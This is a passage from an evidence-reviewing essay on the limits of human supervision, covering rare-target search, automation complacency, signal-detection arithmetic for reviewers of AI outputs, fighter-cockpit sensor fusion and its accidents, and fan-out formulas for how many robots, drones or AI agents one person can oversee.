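Two years later, Fleck and Mitroff offered a reassuring explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*. They had 20 young adults look for a tool among toys, clothes and other objects, and let half of them press a key to reverse their previous answer.

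| Images containing a tool | Missed, no corrections | Missed, corrections allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

Many people had evidently seen the tool but had already pressed "absent" out of habit. An undo button might therefore solve much of the problem, but the study had only ten people in each group, and they spent less than three seconds on an average image. When Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe let people correct their responses to more complex baggage images in 2009, people still often missed rare targets. Slowing people down doesn't reliably help either. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempted fixes, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

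Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. Sixty people each searched 1,420 displays for a T among L shapes, and after a quarter of the displays they reported whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the rare-target effect. These participants received no feedback, which may matter. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, describe a shift in people's criterion for reporting a target as the consistent finding in earlier work, and several studies they discuss found the effect only when people learned after each answer whether they were right. Being told "correct" after hundreds of "nothing here" answers teaches a person how rare the target is. The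 two explanations can both be true, since a person whose mind wanders may also expect to find nothing.

Professionals show the low-prevalence effect too, although the evidence is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in trained radiologists and American airport screeners. Fleck and Mitroff, however, cite a 2003 radiology study that found no significant effect. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, one of the researchers suggests that rarity might explain about half of the cancers missed in breast screening.

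The frequency of each kind of error matters as well as the total error rate. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a luggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An AI system whose outputs are bad 1% of the time may fail in dozens of ways, each far rarer than 1%. A reviewer could learn to catch the common mistakes and still miss most of the unusual ones.

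### Trusting a machine that is usually right

In the experiments on watching and searching, people had to find the target themselves, whereas supervisors of automation have a machine that has already searched. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews studies of how this affects them. It distinguishes complacency, in which people monitor the machine too little, from automation bias, in which they overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it or do something wrong because the machine recommended it.

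People become complacent about automation mainly when other tasks compete for their attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, participants steered and managed fuel in a simple flight simulation while an automatic system watched the engine gauges. They caught only about a third of the faults the system missed when its reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the gauges was their only job, they caught nearly all of them. So overload and misplaced trust are connected, because busy people check less when the machine seems dependable.

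Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. If they are right, the EU's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias offers rather weak protection.

Around 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the word "complacency." A sensible person with several things to watch will look least often at the most reliable one, and so will miss some of its rare failures. These misses make the system less safe, but they don't prove that the person was careless. To show carelessness, researchers would have to work out how often the person should have looked, and few studies did.

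Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, had already argued that the job itself causes the problem. Her examples come mainly from chemical plants and other process industries, where designers automated whatever they could and left operators to watch and take over in an emergency. Skills fade without use, so an operator who has only monitored for years may be clumsy in an emergency. The operator also lacks a current picture of the plant. People who controlled a plant by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

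Bainbridge cites Mackworth to argue that people can't monitor for unlikely faults for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to do it, and someone must then notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee attention, because people can "write down numbers without noticing what they are." A good control system can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

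Bainbridge's central point is that a person asked to monitor a computer's decisions has been given "an impossible task." Companies install the computer because it decides faster than people, weighs more factors and applies its criteria more precisely, but they then ask a person to confirm that it is deciding well. The person can't follow the computer in real time and can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. If human judgment was not good enough to make the decisions, it is unclear how it could be good enough to check them.

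The argument is strongest where checking takes the same knowledge as doing the work, as with a diagnosis or a battle plan. It is less convincing where an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with a completed Sudoku. Bainbridge's paper is also a short argument with few numbers of its own. She cites a study by Ephrath in which a computer aid made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions and checking the aid added to their work. *The ironies of automation*, a review written 30 years later, found that the ironies remained even though technology had become faster and more reliable.

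### Why most of a careful reviewer's flags are wrong

A reviewer can learn to stop flagging outputs when most of their flags turn out to be wrong. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are bad. A reviewer who catches 80% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 5% of the 990 good ones will raise 8 correct flags and about 50 wrong ones, so only about one flag in seven is correct.

This reviewer's work is useful, since it lowers the share of bad outputs from 1% before review to about 0.2% among those approved. But it won't feel useful, because at 60 outputs a day the reviewer raises about three false alarms daily and finds a real problem only about once every two days. Each false alarm takes time to investigate and may annoy whoever is waiting for the output, so the reviewer will naturally want more evidence before flagging anything.

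Signal detection theory allows a rough estimate of what that costs. In its standard model, sensitivity (d′) is the difference between the z-scores of the two rates, where a z-score expresses a percentage as a position on a bell curve:

d′ = z(0.80) − z(0.05) = 0.84 + 1.64 ≈ 2.49

Suppose the reviewer's sensitivity stays at 2.49 and only the criterion changes.

| Reviewer's criterion | Bad outputs caught, of 10 | Good outputs flagged, of 990 | Share of flags that are correct |
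|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 8.0 | 50 | 14% |
| Wrongly flags only 1% of good outputs | 5.6 | 10 | 36% |
| Flags about 10 outputs in total | 4.7 | 5 | 47% |

The reviewer in the last row does what Craig's analysis suggests and reduces the number of flags to match the number of bad outputs. Nearly half of these flags are correct, so colleagues complain less and the reviewer's record looks better. But the reviewer now misses more than half of the bad outputs, despite being as skilled and working as hard as before.

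A stricter criterion is sometimes justified. Moving from the first row to the second avoids about 40 wrong flags and lets through 2.4 more bad outputs, which is a good trade if a bad output does less harm than about 17 wrong flags. That may be true of typos in a draft, but surely not of missed tumors. Reviewers rarely get to compare these harms, because they find out about every false alarm they raise, while a bad output they approved may surface months later or never.

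Improving the AI system makes the reviewer's experience worse. If only 0.1% of outputs are bad and the reviewer returns to the original criterion, 1,000 outputs include just one bad output but still produce about 50 wrong flags. Only about one flag in 63 is then correct.

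## What tests and accidents with fused displays show

Trained combat pilots might cope with a crowded screen better than the volunteers in most attention experiments, but there are few public studies of this. The most useful are by Erland Svensson and his colleagues at Sweden's National Defence Research Establishment, who studied fighter pilots in simulators and in the air during the 1990s.

### Swedish pilots under a growing information load

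In Svensson and colleagues' *Information Complexity* (1997), 18 pilots flew 72 simulated low-level, high-speed missions. They had to control their altitude while using a tactical display inside the cockpit, and the amount of information on it varied with the tactical situation. The researchers recorded flight data continuously, filmed the pilots' eyes, measured their heart rates and asked the pilots to rate their workload on three scales, including the NASA-TLX.

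Even a moderately complex display interfered with flying. Pilots flew higher, their altitude varied more, and they took longer to correct altitude errors. Information load correlated most strongly with flight performance 20 to 40 seconds later. That correlation was 0.60, so changes in load accounted for about 36% of the variation in performance. A pilot who has just studied a busy display may therefore seem fine at first but drift off altitude half a minute later.

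The eye recordings suggest how this happens. *Models of Pilot Performance for Systems and Mission Evaluation* (Svensson, Angelborg-Thanderz and Wilson, 1999) reports that as more objects appeared on the display, the pilots made more long looks down at it and more short looks outside. The researchers classed a downward look of four seconds or more as critical. At 250 meters per second, a jet covers a kilometer in that time. The more often pilots looked down for that long, the higher they rated their workload (a correlation of 0.51).

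Pilots who flew well also tended to handle the tactical information well, with a correlation of 0.59. The display could still take attention away from flying, because skilled pilots can do both jobs better than weaker ones and yet fly less precisely when their own screens fill up. Heart rate was a poor gauge of overload, since it followed the amount of displayed information mainly in the pilots who performed well and had a correlation of only 0.34 with rated workload.

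The display in the experiment became busier because the tactical situation did, and a fuller screen usually meant more to decide as well as more to look at, so the results can't show how much of the harm came from the symbols themselves.

Svensson and colleagues then studied real flights. In 1995, 20 pilots from two squadrons flew 150 training missions in the Viggen, a Swedish fighter, and the researchers analyzed 144 of them. The missions ranged from simple exercises to fights against escorted attack formations. The researchers sorted them into five groups of about 30, based on how complex the pilots rated them at briefings. After each mission, the pilot answered about 90 questions.

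Workload rose almost linearly from the simplest group to the most complex. Situation awareness and performance fell slightly at first, then much further in the two most complex groups. Svensson and colleagues concluded that pilots kept up their performance by trying harder, until that no longer worked. The pilots then shut out information to concentrate on what they considered most important, which the researchers call "mental tunnel vision." This is probably the closest thing in the public record to a description of saturation in a fighter.

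The study relies on pilots' own ratings of complexity, workload, awareness and performance, however, so a pilot unhappy with a mission might have given poor marks for everything. The researchers had planned to check performance against the aircraft's recordings, but a tight training schedule left time to do so for only about 15% of the missions. In their statistical model, mission difficulty explained no more than 5% of the variation in rated performance. The hardest missions went worse on average, but knowing a mission's difficulty would barely have helped predict how well a particular pilot would do.

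The researchers distinguished how hard it was to survey the symbols on the tactical display from how hard it was to integrate the information and make decisions. When they used both to predict workload, integration and decisions had a weight of 0.52, while surveying the symbols had a weight of −0.04, which is effectively zero. Removing symbols from a screen may therefore save less effort than it appears to, unless the computer also does some of the integration. Sensor fusion does some of the integration but leaves the decisions to the pilot.

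In a third study, 15 pilots flew 40 simulated missions that the researchers had made as complex as they realistically could, with radar jamming and sometimes no help from ground controllers. As the task became more complex, the pilots' hearts beat faster, their eyes moved more often between displays, and they blinked less. These measures don't depend on the pilots' opinions, but jamming and the loss of ground control change the whole mission, so this study doesn't isolate the display's effect either. None of the three studies changed only the number of symbols while keeping the enemy the same.

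### False tracks in the F-35

The Viggen's displays were simpler than the F-35's. Public evidence about the F-35 comes mainly from the Pentagon's Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), whose office judges weapons independently of the program that develops them. The office has raised concerns about the cockpit since before the jet could fight. DOT&E's *F-35A Ready For Training Operational Utility Evaluation* (2013) listed the radar, the helmet display, and the controls for the radios and navigation among the areas that needed attention.

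Fusion was a persistent problem. Business Insider quoted a test report that described fusion in the 2BS5 software as "still deficient," both for the jet's own sensors and for data from outside. The infrared cameras around the aircraft also produced many false alarms and false target tracks.

DOT&E's fiscal 2015 report, *F-35 JSF*, covered the next stage, the Block 2B software that the Marine Corps was using when it declared its jets ready for limited combat. Faults in fusion, electronic warfare and weapons employment led to "ambiguous threat displays." In 11 of the test team's 12 completed weapons trials, controllers had to help the pilot find, identify or attack the target. For some trials the team also made the task easier in ways a pilot could not in combat, for example by changing the spacing between targets or restricting how they maneuvered.

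The faults grew worse in the conditions where the Air Force most needs fusion. Michael Gilmore, then the head of DOT&E, told the US Senate in April 2016 that an early version of the next software had performed poorly in a dense and realistic signal environment. Both detection and fusion suffered, he said, and flying several F-35s together made the problem worse (Gilmore, 2016). With more aircraft, the software has more reports to match and more chances to match them wrongly.

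Gilmore's last annual report describes how this affected pilots. *F-35 Continues to Stumble*, an article by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group critical of the program, quotes the report at length. Fusion produced false tracks that showed one aircraft as two. When F-35s shared data, the network also created split tracks and sometimes dropped real ones, so pilots could not be sure what was there. Gilmore wrote that these systems "continue to degrade battlespace awareness and increase pilot workload," and that working around the faults took up pilots' time.

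Defense Update reported that pilots learned in training to work around duplicates by switching off sensors. A duplicate can't appear if only one sensor reports the aircraft, but the pilot loses whatever the other sensor contributed. In the earlier example of merging two reports, turning off the infrared sensor would raise the error in the aircraft's sideways position from about 20 meters to 100. Gilmore called the method "unacceptable for combat" because it defeats the purpose of fusing the sensors.

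The pilots who did this had too much on the screen, but much of the excess was false. A ghost aircraft takes more attention than an ordinary symbol, since the pilot has to decide whether it is real and may also begin to doubt the symbols around it. This kind of overload comes from a failure to filter out false tracks, so it is little evidence of how many correct tracks a pilot could handle.

The helmet projects flight data and target symbols onto the visor, over the pilot's view. Test pilots reported in 2015 that a new version had less jitter and better alignment, but in later weapons tests several pilots said "symbol clutter" hid ground targets and called the display "operationally unusable and potentially unsafe." More accurate tracks would not have fixed this, because even a perfectly accurate symbol can cover what the pilot is trying to see.

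Sometimes pilots had too little information. In 2017 DOT&E reported that pilots could not confirm the coordinates the jet had sent to a guided bomb, even though they were responsible for the attack and the coordinates were one of its most important details.

Responding to Gilmore's 2016 findings, the F-35 program office said that "All of the issues are well-known" to it, the armed services, foreign partners and industry. The office accepted the faults and disputed only that they were news. Many defects were probably to be expected in a jet still under development, but DOT&E's fiscal 2016 report, *F-35 JSF*, counted 276 combat deficiencies that the services considered critical to correct, and the newest software included attempted fixes for fewer than half of them.

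Lockheed Martin, by contrast, promised pilots "unmatched situational awareness," and some pilots, including the company's own Monessa Balzhiser, have praised the display. Their praise doesn't contradict Gilmore's findings, because they were comparing the F-35 with older jets, while he was judging whether it was ready for combat. A pilot who once merged three displays mentally can find the F-35 much easier to use even if it sometimes shows two aircraft where there is one. Neither side published a trial in which the same pilots flew the same mission with and without fusion, which would be needed to measure how much fusion reduces a pilot's workload.

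### What later tests leave open

The Pentagon has since collected much better data, but it hasn't released the part relevant here. DOT&E (2024) describes the F-35's formal combat trials, which ran from 2018 to 2023 on test ranges and in a simulator with realistic cockpits. After the trials, pilots rated their average and peak workload from 1 ("nothing to do") to 7 ("overloaded"), with 4 ("busy") as the best level. They also rated how usable the cockpit was and, after simulator missions, how well it kept them aware of friendly and enemy forces.

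The published response counts add up to 602 workload ratings. In most types of mission, at least 84% of the pilots responded. The public version of the assessment omits the ratings themselves, which could show whether peak workload reached 7 and in which missions.

Even the full results would need careful reading. In the range trials, a computer simulated the enemy missiles and the warnings pilots received about them, assuming perfectly accurate tracking. DOT&E thought these warnings very probably worked much better than the real system would in combat. The close air support trials had no changing ground battle or time pressure, so pilots may have reported less workload than they would in a war.

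One finding about high workload was not redacted. On missions to find targets and direct other aircraft to them, pilots needed to keep a list of what they had found. The F-35 could mark points and add some of them to an attack list, but it had no single, complete list with space for notes, so pilots often wrote one by hand on a pad strapped to the knee. They were overloaded partly because the cockpit lacked an editable list. Only six pilot responses cover this type of mission, but the cause is clear enough, and removing symbols from the display would not have helped.

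DOT&E's fiscal 2025 report, *F-35 Lightning II*, covers newer software but contains nothing about false tracks or pilot workload. It does explain why current evidence is so thin. The developers planned three iterations of software version 30R08 and needed at least 13. Testers stopped operational testing in February 2024 because of severe deficiencies and unstable software, and full test missions began only in September 2025. DOT&E could not judge how effective the version would be in combat. The latest software was more stable, but testers filed 17 new deficiency reports during the year, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions.

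The public record doesn't show whether the false tracks seen in 2016 still occur. An improvement in one version might have been lost in the next.

The fiscal 2025 report also gives a reason to be cautious about pilots' accounts in general. When the jet's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to reset them in flight. The maintenance system can't log these resets automatically, and pilots have historically underreported them after landing. If pilots underreport something as definite as a system reset, they probably also underreport brief moments of confusion about a symbol.

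### USS Vincennes and the missing altitude

Accident investigators usually publish more detail than weapons testers do. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus that had just taken off from Bandar Abbas in Iran, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, and its crew had mistaken the airliner for an F-14 fighter. About seven minutes passed between the takeoff and the missile launch.

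The ship's Aegis combat system combined its own radar tracks with tracks from other ships and showed them on large shared screens. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, found that the system had tracked the airliner correctly. Its recordings showed the aircraft climbing steadily, but crew members told the captain it was descending toward them.

The large screens did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small numerical display and compare each reading with the one he remembered to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. He did this during a gun battle, with several people talking over the ship's internal circuits. Information overload may well have contributed, but the crew also couldn't see at a glance whether the aircraft was climbing, which was crucial.

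Merging tracks may have added to the confusion. The Vincennes and a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had each given the airliner a different track number. The system recognized the duplicate and kept the number from the Sides, and the discarded number later went to a Navy aircraft far away. Some analysts suspect that when the captain asked about the old number, somebody read him the Navy aircraft's altitude. This would explain the reports of a descent, but nobody has proved it. If it is right, the crew did not notice that the software had correctly removed a duplicate.

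Fogarty's team put more weight on stress and expectation. The crew had heard that Iran was operating F-14s from Bandar Abbas, and once someone had called the contact an F-14, others interpreted what they saw to fit. Commander David Carlson, captain of the Sides, later wrote that he had judged the same aircraft to be no threat. His ship was less advanced and was not in a gunfight, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the display. It does show that officers could reach the right answer from the information available at the time.

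The Navy responded with a research program called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress. Jeffrey Morrison and colleagues built an additional display that showed how each contact had behaved over time and the evidence for and against treating it as a threat. This gave officers more information, arranged around the decision they had to make. The researchers tested the display with eight teams of experienced officers in simulated crises. With it, the teams spent less time asking one another what was going on, identified more of the critical contacts early, and took more defensive action against imminent threats.

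In a later experiment on reducing clutter, Mark St. John and colleagues (2005) had 27 experienced Navy personnel monitor a crowded airspace in a simulation while software dimmed the aircraft it rated less threatening. Participants responded to real threats 25% faster than with an ordinary display, and 25 of the 27 preferred the dimming. They also kept spot-checking the dimmed aircraft, which remained visible. This is better evidence about clutter than anything in the public F-35 record, because the dimming changed the display without changing the threats. However, the participants worked at consoles and did not also have to fly an aircraft.

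### Patriot and the wrong label

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews of the Patriot air defense system shot down two friendly aircraft. On March 23 they hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. On April 2 they hit a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The system had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile.

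The crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to judge a single symbol, which appeared to be a missile heading straight for them. The British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognizing such missiles were too broad. The battery also received no usable identification signal from the Tornado, and it was operating without the communications equipment that would have given it a wider picture. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

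Waiting went against the crew's training. The board reported that they had learned to recognize generic threats but had not practiced identifying false alarms. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust it. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied Patriot crews for decades, made the same criticism and blamed training that drilled routines without building the expertise to question the system.

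The task force also noted that the conditions were unusual. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, but in Iraq the system engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the software misclassified only one sortie in 10,000 as a missile, it would report about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and nearly a third of its missile warnings would be wrong. Crews could not have known this from experience, since most of their members had never seen a real attack.

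Excess information explains little of the Tornado shootdown, because a less crowded screen would have shown the same wrong label. The crew needed independent evidence about the aircraft, enough time to use it, and a reason to doubt the computer's label.

### The F-35A crash at Eglin

On May 19, 2020, an F-35A crashed during a night landing at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The pilot ejected and survived. Air Force investigators found that he had landed at 202 knots, about 50 knots too fast, because he had left an automatic speed-hold function engaged. The jet bounced and began to pitch up and down, and its flight control system then moved the tail surfaces in ways that conflicted with his commands. The investigators named the landing speed and this conflict as the causes.

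The helmet's symbols did not line up properly with the outside world, so they misled the pilot about his approach to the runway, and he concentrated on correcting for the misalignment. The display's green glow also made it harder to see outside in the dark. The investigators listed this distraction among the contributing factors, along with fatigue, a poor instrument check, reliance on the speed hold and gaps in his knowledge of the flight controls.

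The Eglin crash has no real bearing on sensor fusion. The pilot had no enemy tracks to sort out, and nothing suggests that he faced an unusual number of symbols. He focused on one misaligned set of symbols and did not notice a correct speed reading. The crash is reasonable evidence that a helmet display can distract a tired pilot during a demanding task, but not that this pilot had too much data.

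### How strong the evidence is

The three accidents support different explanations to different degrees. The ratings below are judgments based on the investigators' findings.

| Accident | Excess information | Interface design | Misplaced trust in the machine | Fatigue or stress | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | Some support | Strong | Little | Strong | Some |
| Patriot and the Tornado, 2003 | Little | Some | Strong | Little | Strong |
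| F-35A at Eglin, 2020 | Little | Strong | Some | Some | Some |

The causes also interact. Stress makes a badly designed readout harder to use, and a poorly trained crew has little choice but to trust the machine. Three accidents can't show how often any of this happens, because investigators examine the flights and engagements that went wrong, and nobody counts the times a fused display prevented a mistake.

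The tests and accidents are good evidence that a demanding tactical picture can make pilots fly worse, that pilots under enough pressure ignore information, and that faulty fusion adds to their workload. They are weaker evidence that an accurate fused display overloads pilots in modern fighters. Svensson's team couldn't separate the effects of the display from those of the fight, the F-35 testers mostly described software defects, and the accidents had more to do with information that was missing, wrong or hard to read than with too much of it. People who cite the cockpit as proof that too much data overwhelms humans are going well beyond this evidence.

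No public study gives the number of tracks at which a pilot saturates. The Swedish simulator study found some harm at moderate complexity, while in the real flights performance dropped clearly only in the two hardest groups of missions. These results can't be converted into a track limit, because "complexity" had no fixed unit and the pilots rated it in the air. There may be no single limit, since twenty airliners on known routes could demand less attention than two fighters turning toward the pilot.

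The Pentagon could narrow the range with the simulator it already has. Testers could show the same pilots the same enemy formation several times, vary the number of neutral aircraft and false tracks on the display, and count the threats the pilots miss. If anyone has run that test, the results are not public.

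## Calculating how much one person can supervise

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate fan-out, the number of machines or tasks that one person can supervise at once. They developed it for machines that mostly run by themselves and need occasional help, a situation closer to managing several AI agents than to flying a fighter.

### The fan-out formula

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base fan-out on two measurements. Neglect time is how long a robot keeps working acceptably when nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long a person then needs to get it working well again. The formula is:

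fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Suppose a robot works alone for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention. While it works, the person can help five other robots for two minutes each, and by then the first one needs help again. One person can therefore run six robots (10/2 + 1).

Fan-out depends only on the ratio of the two times. Either doubling the neglect time to 20 minutes or halving the interaction time to one minute raises it to 11. But a longer neglect time isn't always an improvement. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a robot driving toward an obstacle can go longer without help if it drives more slowly. A robot can also appear to make good progress while heading into a dead end. Similarly, an AI agent can write tidy code for the wrong feature, and measuring its neglect time by apparent progress would overestimate it.

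Interaction time is even harder to measure, because most of it is thinking. The person has to choose which robot to help, work out what has happened to it, plan what it should do and turn that plan into commands. Choosing a robot and recalling what each one was doing both take longer when there are more robots. If running six robots raises the interaction time from two minutes to three, fan-out falls to about 4.3, so the person can't run six. Olsen and Goodrich suspect that catching up on each robot's situation limits fan-out more than anything else, however capable the robots are.

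Software can choose which robot the person should attend to next, but it may choose badly. Olsen and Goodrich compare this to a security system that shows a guard whichever camera has detected the most movement. In a windstorm, the guard sees a lot of waving trees. A person sent to a robot without knowing why may also take longer to understand its problem.

Researchers can check the formula by giving people more and more robots until the team's performance stops improving. A quicker method is to give someone too many robots and count how many are working properly at any moment. Olsen and Wood later developed a version in *Fan-out* that uses activity time, which is how long a robot stays active, instead of neglect time.

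### What waiting does to the result

The basic formula assumes that the person notices every problem at once and is always free to deal with it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption for uncrewed aircraft, or UAVs. They added the time an aircraft spends waiting for help:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

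With two minutes of waiting, the earlier example gives 10/(2 + 2) + 1 = 3.5. Rounded down to whole machines, the number one person can supervise drops from six to three.

Waiting also changes which improvements are worth making. Without it, doubling the neglect time raised fan-out as much as halving the interaction time. With two minutes of waiting, doubling the neglect time raises fan-out to 6, but halving the interaction time raises it only to 4.3, because faster help doesn't shorten the time a machine waits for someone to notice its problem.

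The formula counts a minute of waiting as if it used up a minute of the person's time, but someone can take on more machines and let them wait longer. That may be fine for an agent that has paused to ask about a spreadsheet, but it could be disastrous for an aircraft flying toward a missile site. Waiting time also depends on the number of machines, so a waiting time measured with four may be too low for eight. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a prediction of what a particular person can manage.

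They tested the idea with 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defenses. Participants completed two 30-minute sessions, one with seven events that forced them to change the plan and one with 13. Aircraft waited an average of 82 seconds while the operator worked out a solution, 35 seconds in a queue behind other aircraft, and 264 seconds because the operator hadn't realized anything was wrong.

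Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. The researchers attributed waiting to lost awareness only when the operator was not busy with another task, so most of the delay did not come from having too much to do at that moment. A second operator would shorten the queue, but might overlook the same aircraft.

Each participant used one of four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the computer armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds. Including waiting time in the calculation reduced the predicted capacity by 36% even in that version, and by up to 67% across the four versions.

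The operators who struggled most had a tool that highlighted periods when several aircraft would need attention at once and suggested schedule changes to avoid the clash. A fix sometimes created a new clash elsewhere, and the operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they lost track of the aircraft. But only three people used each version, and none had operated a real UAV. The researchers warn against applying the numbers to other jobs. The experiment is better evidence that waiting matters than for any particular percentage.

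### Sixteen missiles and the 70% mark

Cummings and Guerlain ran a larger experiment in 2007, in which 42 US Navy personnel supervised simulated missiles already in flight. The missiles flew and navigated by themselves, and participants redirected them to urgent new targets while doing other tasks of varying difficulty. Participants handled 8, 12 or 16 missiles.

At 16, their performance was significantly worse on three objective measures, and so was their situation awareness. Cummings and Guerlain compared this with research on air traffic controllers, who performed worse with 17 aircraft than with 10 or 11. They tested no number between 12 and 16, so they could not tell where in that range the decline began.

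They also measured utilization, the share of working time a person spends actively on tasks. Performance dropped significantly at about 70% utilization. Utilization could be more useful than a count of missiles, because a manager can measure it in many kinds of work. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that the threshold might apply more widely, and Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies that support it.

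The basic fan-out formula looks optimistic when compared with the 70% mark. Six robots that each need two minutes in every 12 would keep a person 100% busy. At 70%, the same person could handle 4.2, or four in practice. Reviewers and their managers could use the mark as a warning sign, but low utilization doesn't prove that anyone is paying attention. In the four-aircraft experiment, operators left aircraft waiting even when they had nothing else to do.

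The missile experiment produced one of the highest estimates in this field. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* (Cummings, Bruni, Mercier and colleagues, 2007) reviewed studies of people controlling several uncrewed vehicles and found that one person could control between two and twelve.

| What one person supervised | Number | What the person still had to do |
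|---|---:|---|
| Small UAVs | 2 | Oversee navigation and sensors, with reliable automation |
| Uncrewed combat aircraft | 4 | Accept, reject or replace the computer's plans |
| Aircraft attacking air defenses | 5 | Manage the mission as demands changed |
| Search munitions | 8 | Set high-level goals |
| Missiles in flight | 12 | Redirect missiles to new targets |

The numbers rise mainly because the person does less for each vehicle, but they also come from different tests. The estimate of eight depended on the munitions coordinating with one another in ways that were not yet operational. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues found the studies hard to compare because "control" meant different things in each and the amount of automation varied.

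A capacity figure can also hide poor checking. In the research behind the estimate of four combat aircraft, operators got used to "automatically accepting the usually correct proposals" from the aircraft. With more automation, they attacked more non-targets. They kept up with the proposals, so they would have scored well on a measure that counted only approvals.

Researchers disagree about whether the computer should ask people for approval or act unless they object. One group in the review found that people supervising up to four UAVs performed best when the computer needed their consent before acting. Cummings and Mitchell found less waiting when the computer acted unless someone vetoed it. Asking for consent keeps people involved but gives them more to do, while a veto saves work but lets the action go ahead if the person isn't paying attention.

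### Fighter pilots who direct other aircraft

The US Air Force is adding supervision to the fighter pilot's job. It plans to pair crewed fighters with Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that use their own software to carry out a pilot's instructions. The single-seat F-22 will be the first fighter to direct them.

On October 21, 2025, an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger drone over a Nevada test range, according to Defense One (2025). General Atomics, which makes the drone, paid for the demonstration. Defense Magazine's *USAF Achieves Breakthrough* describes another exercise in which an F-22 directed one MQ-20. The drone changed course, flew patrol patterns and simulated attacks on other aircraft. *Autonodyne's Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) reports a similar demonstration involving an F-35 at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

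In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot directed a YFQ-44A, one of the aircraft that companies are developing for the program. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) quotes the Air Force's announcement, which describes the pilot as a "quarterback" who gave "high-level tactical directives to a single YFQ-44A." The drone's software turned those directives into maneuvers and simulated combat tasks.

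In 2025 the Air Force Research Laboratory announced that the pilots of an F-16C and an F-15E had each controlled two XQ-58A drones in a training scenario.

These tests showed that a pilot can send commands from a fighter and that a drone can carry them out. The public accounts don't include workload scores, the share of time the pilot spent on the drone, or how well the pilot flew compared with a mission without a drone, so nobody can calculate a pilot's fan-out from them. A demonstration with one drone might have left the pilot with plenty of spare attention or almost none.

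People in the industry have doubts about the tablets. TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had tried one in a jet. He said "it was really hard to fly the airplane" while thinking about the other aircraft, let alone operate his own jet's weapon system. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's advanced projects division, said that many in the Air Force saw a touch-based interface as perhaps the fastest way to start experimenting, but not necessarily the final design. Both companies sell alternatives to today's arrangements, which gives both men a commercial reason to doubt the tablets, though Atwood's own company was using them.

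### What a second seat could add

Adding a crew member is the obvious alternative to a better interface, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose flying and fighting take up half of a pilot's time, and performance suffers when the pilot is busy more than 70% of the time. The remaining 20% is enough for only one drone that needs two minutes of attention in every 12, or about 17% of the pilot's time. A second crew member who did nothing else could supervise four such drones within the same 70% limit.

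Those inputs are invented, and the real benefit would be smaller. The two people would spend time telling each other what they were doing, as F-15E crews already do. In combat, the pilot's own aircraft might take nearly all of the pilot's attention just when a drone needed help.

India's withdrawal from a stealth fighter program with Russia is weak evidence about how many people a modern fighter needs, although the program is sometimes cited to show that one pilot is not enough. India originally wanted a two-seat version of the aircraft, which Sukhoi and Hindustan Aeronautics Limited planned to develop together. India later switched to a single-seat design and left the project in 2018. Press reports attributed the withdrawal to cost and to doubts about the aircraft's stealth and engines.

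China built a two-seat stealth fighter, the J-20S, and showed it at a military parade in Beijing in September 2025. Commentators often suggest that the person in the back will direct drones or manage electronic warfare. That is a plausible guess, but it isn't evidence that pilots of the single-seat J-20 were overloaded, and a second seat is also useful for training.

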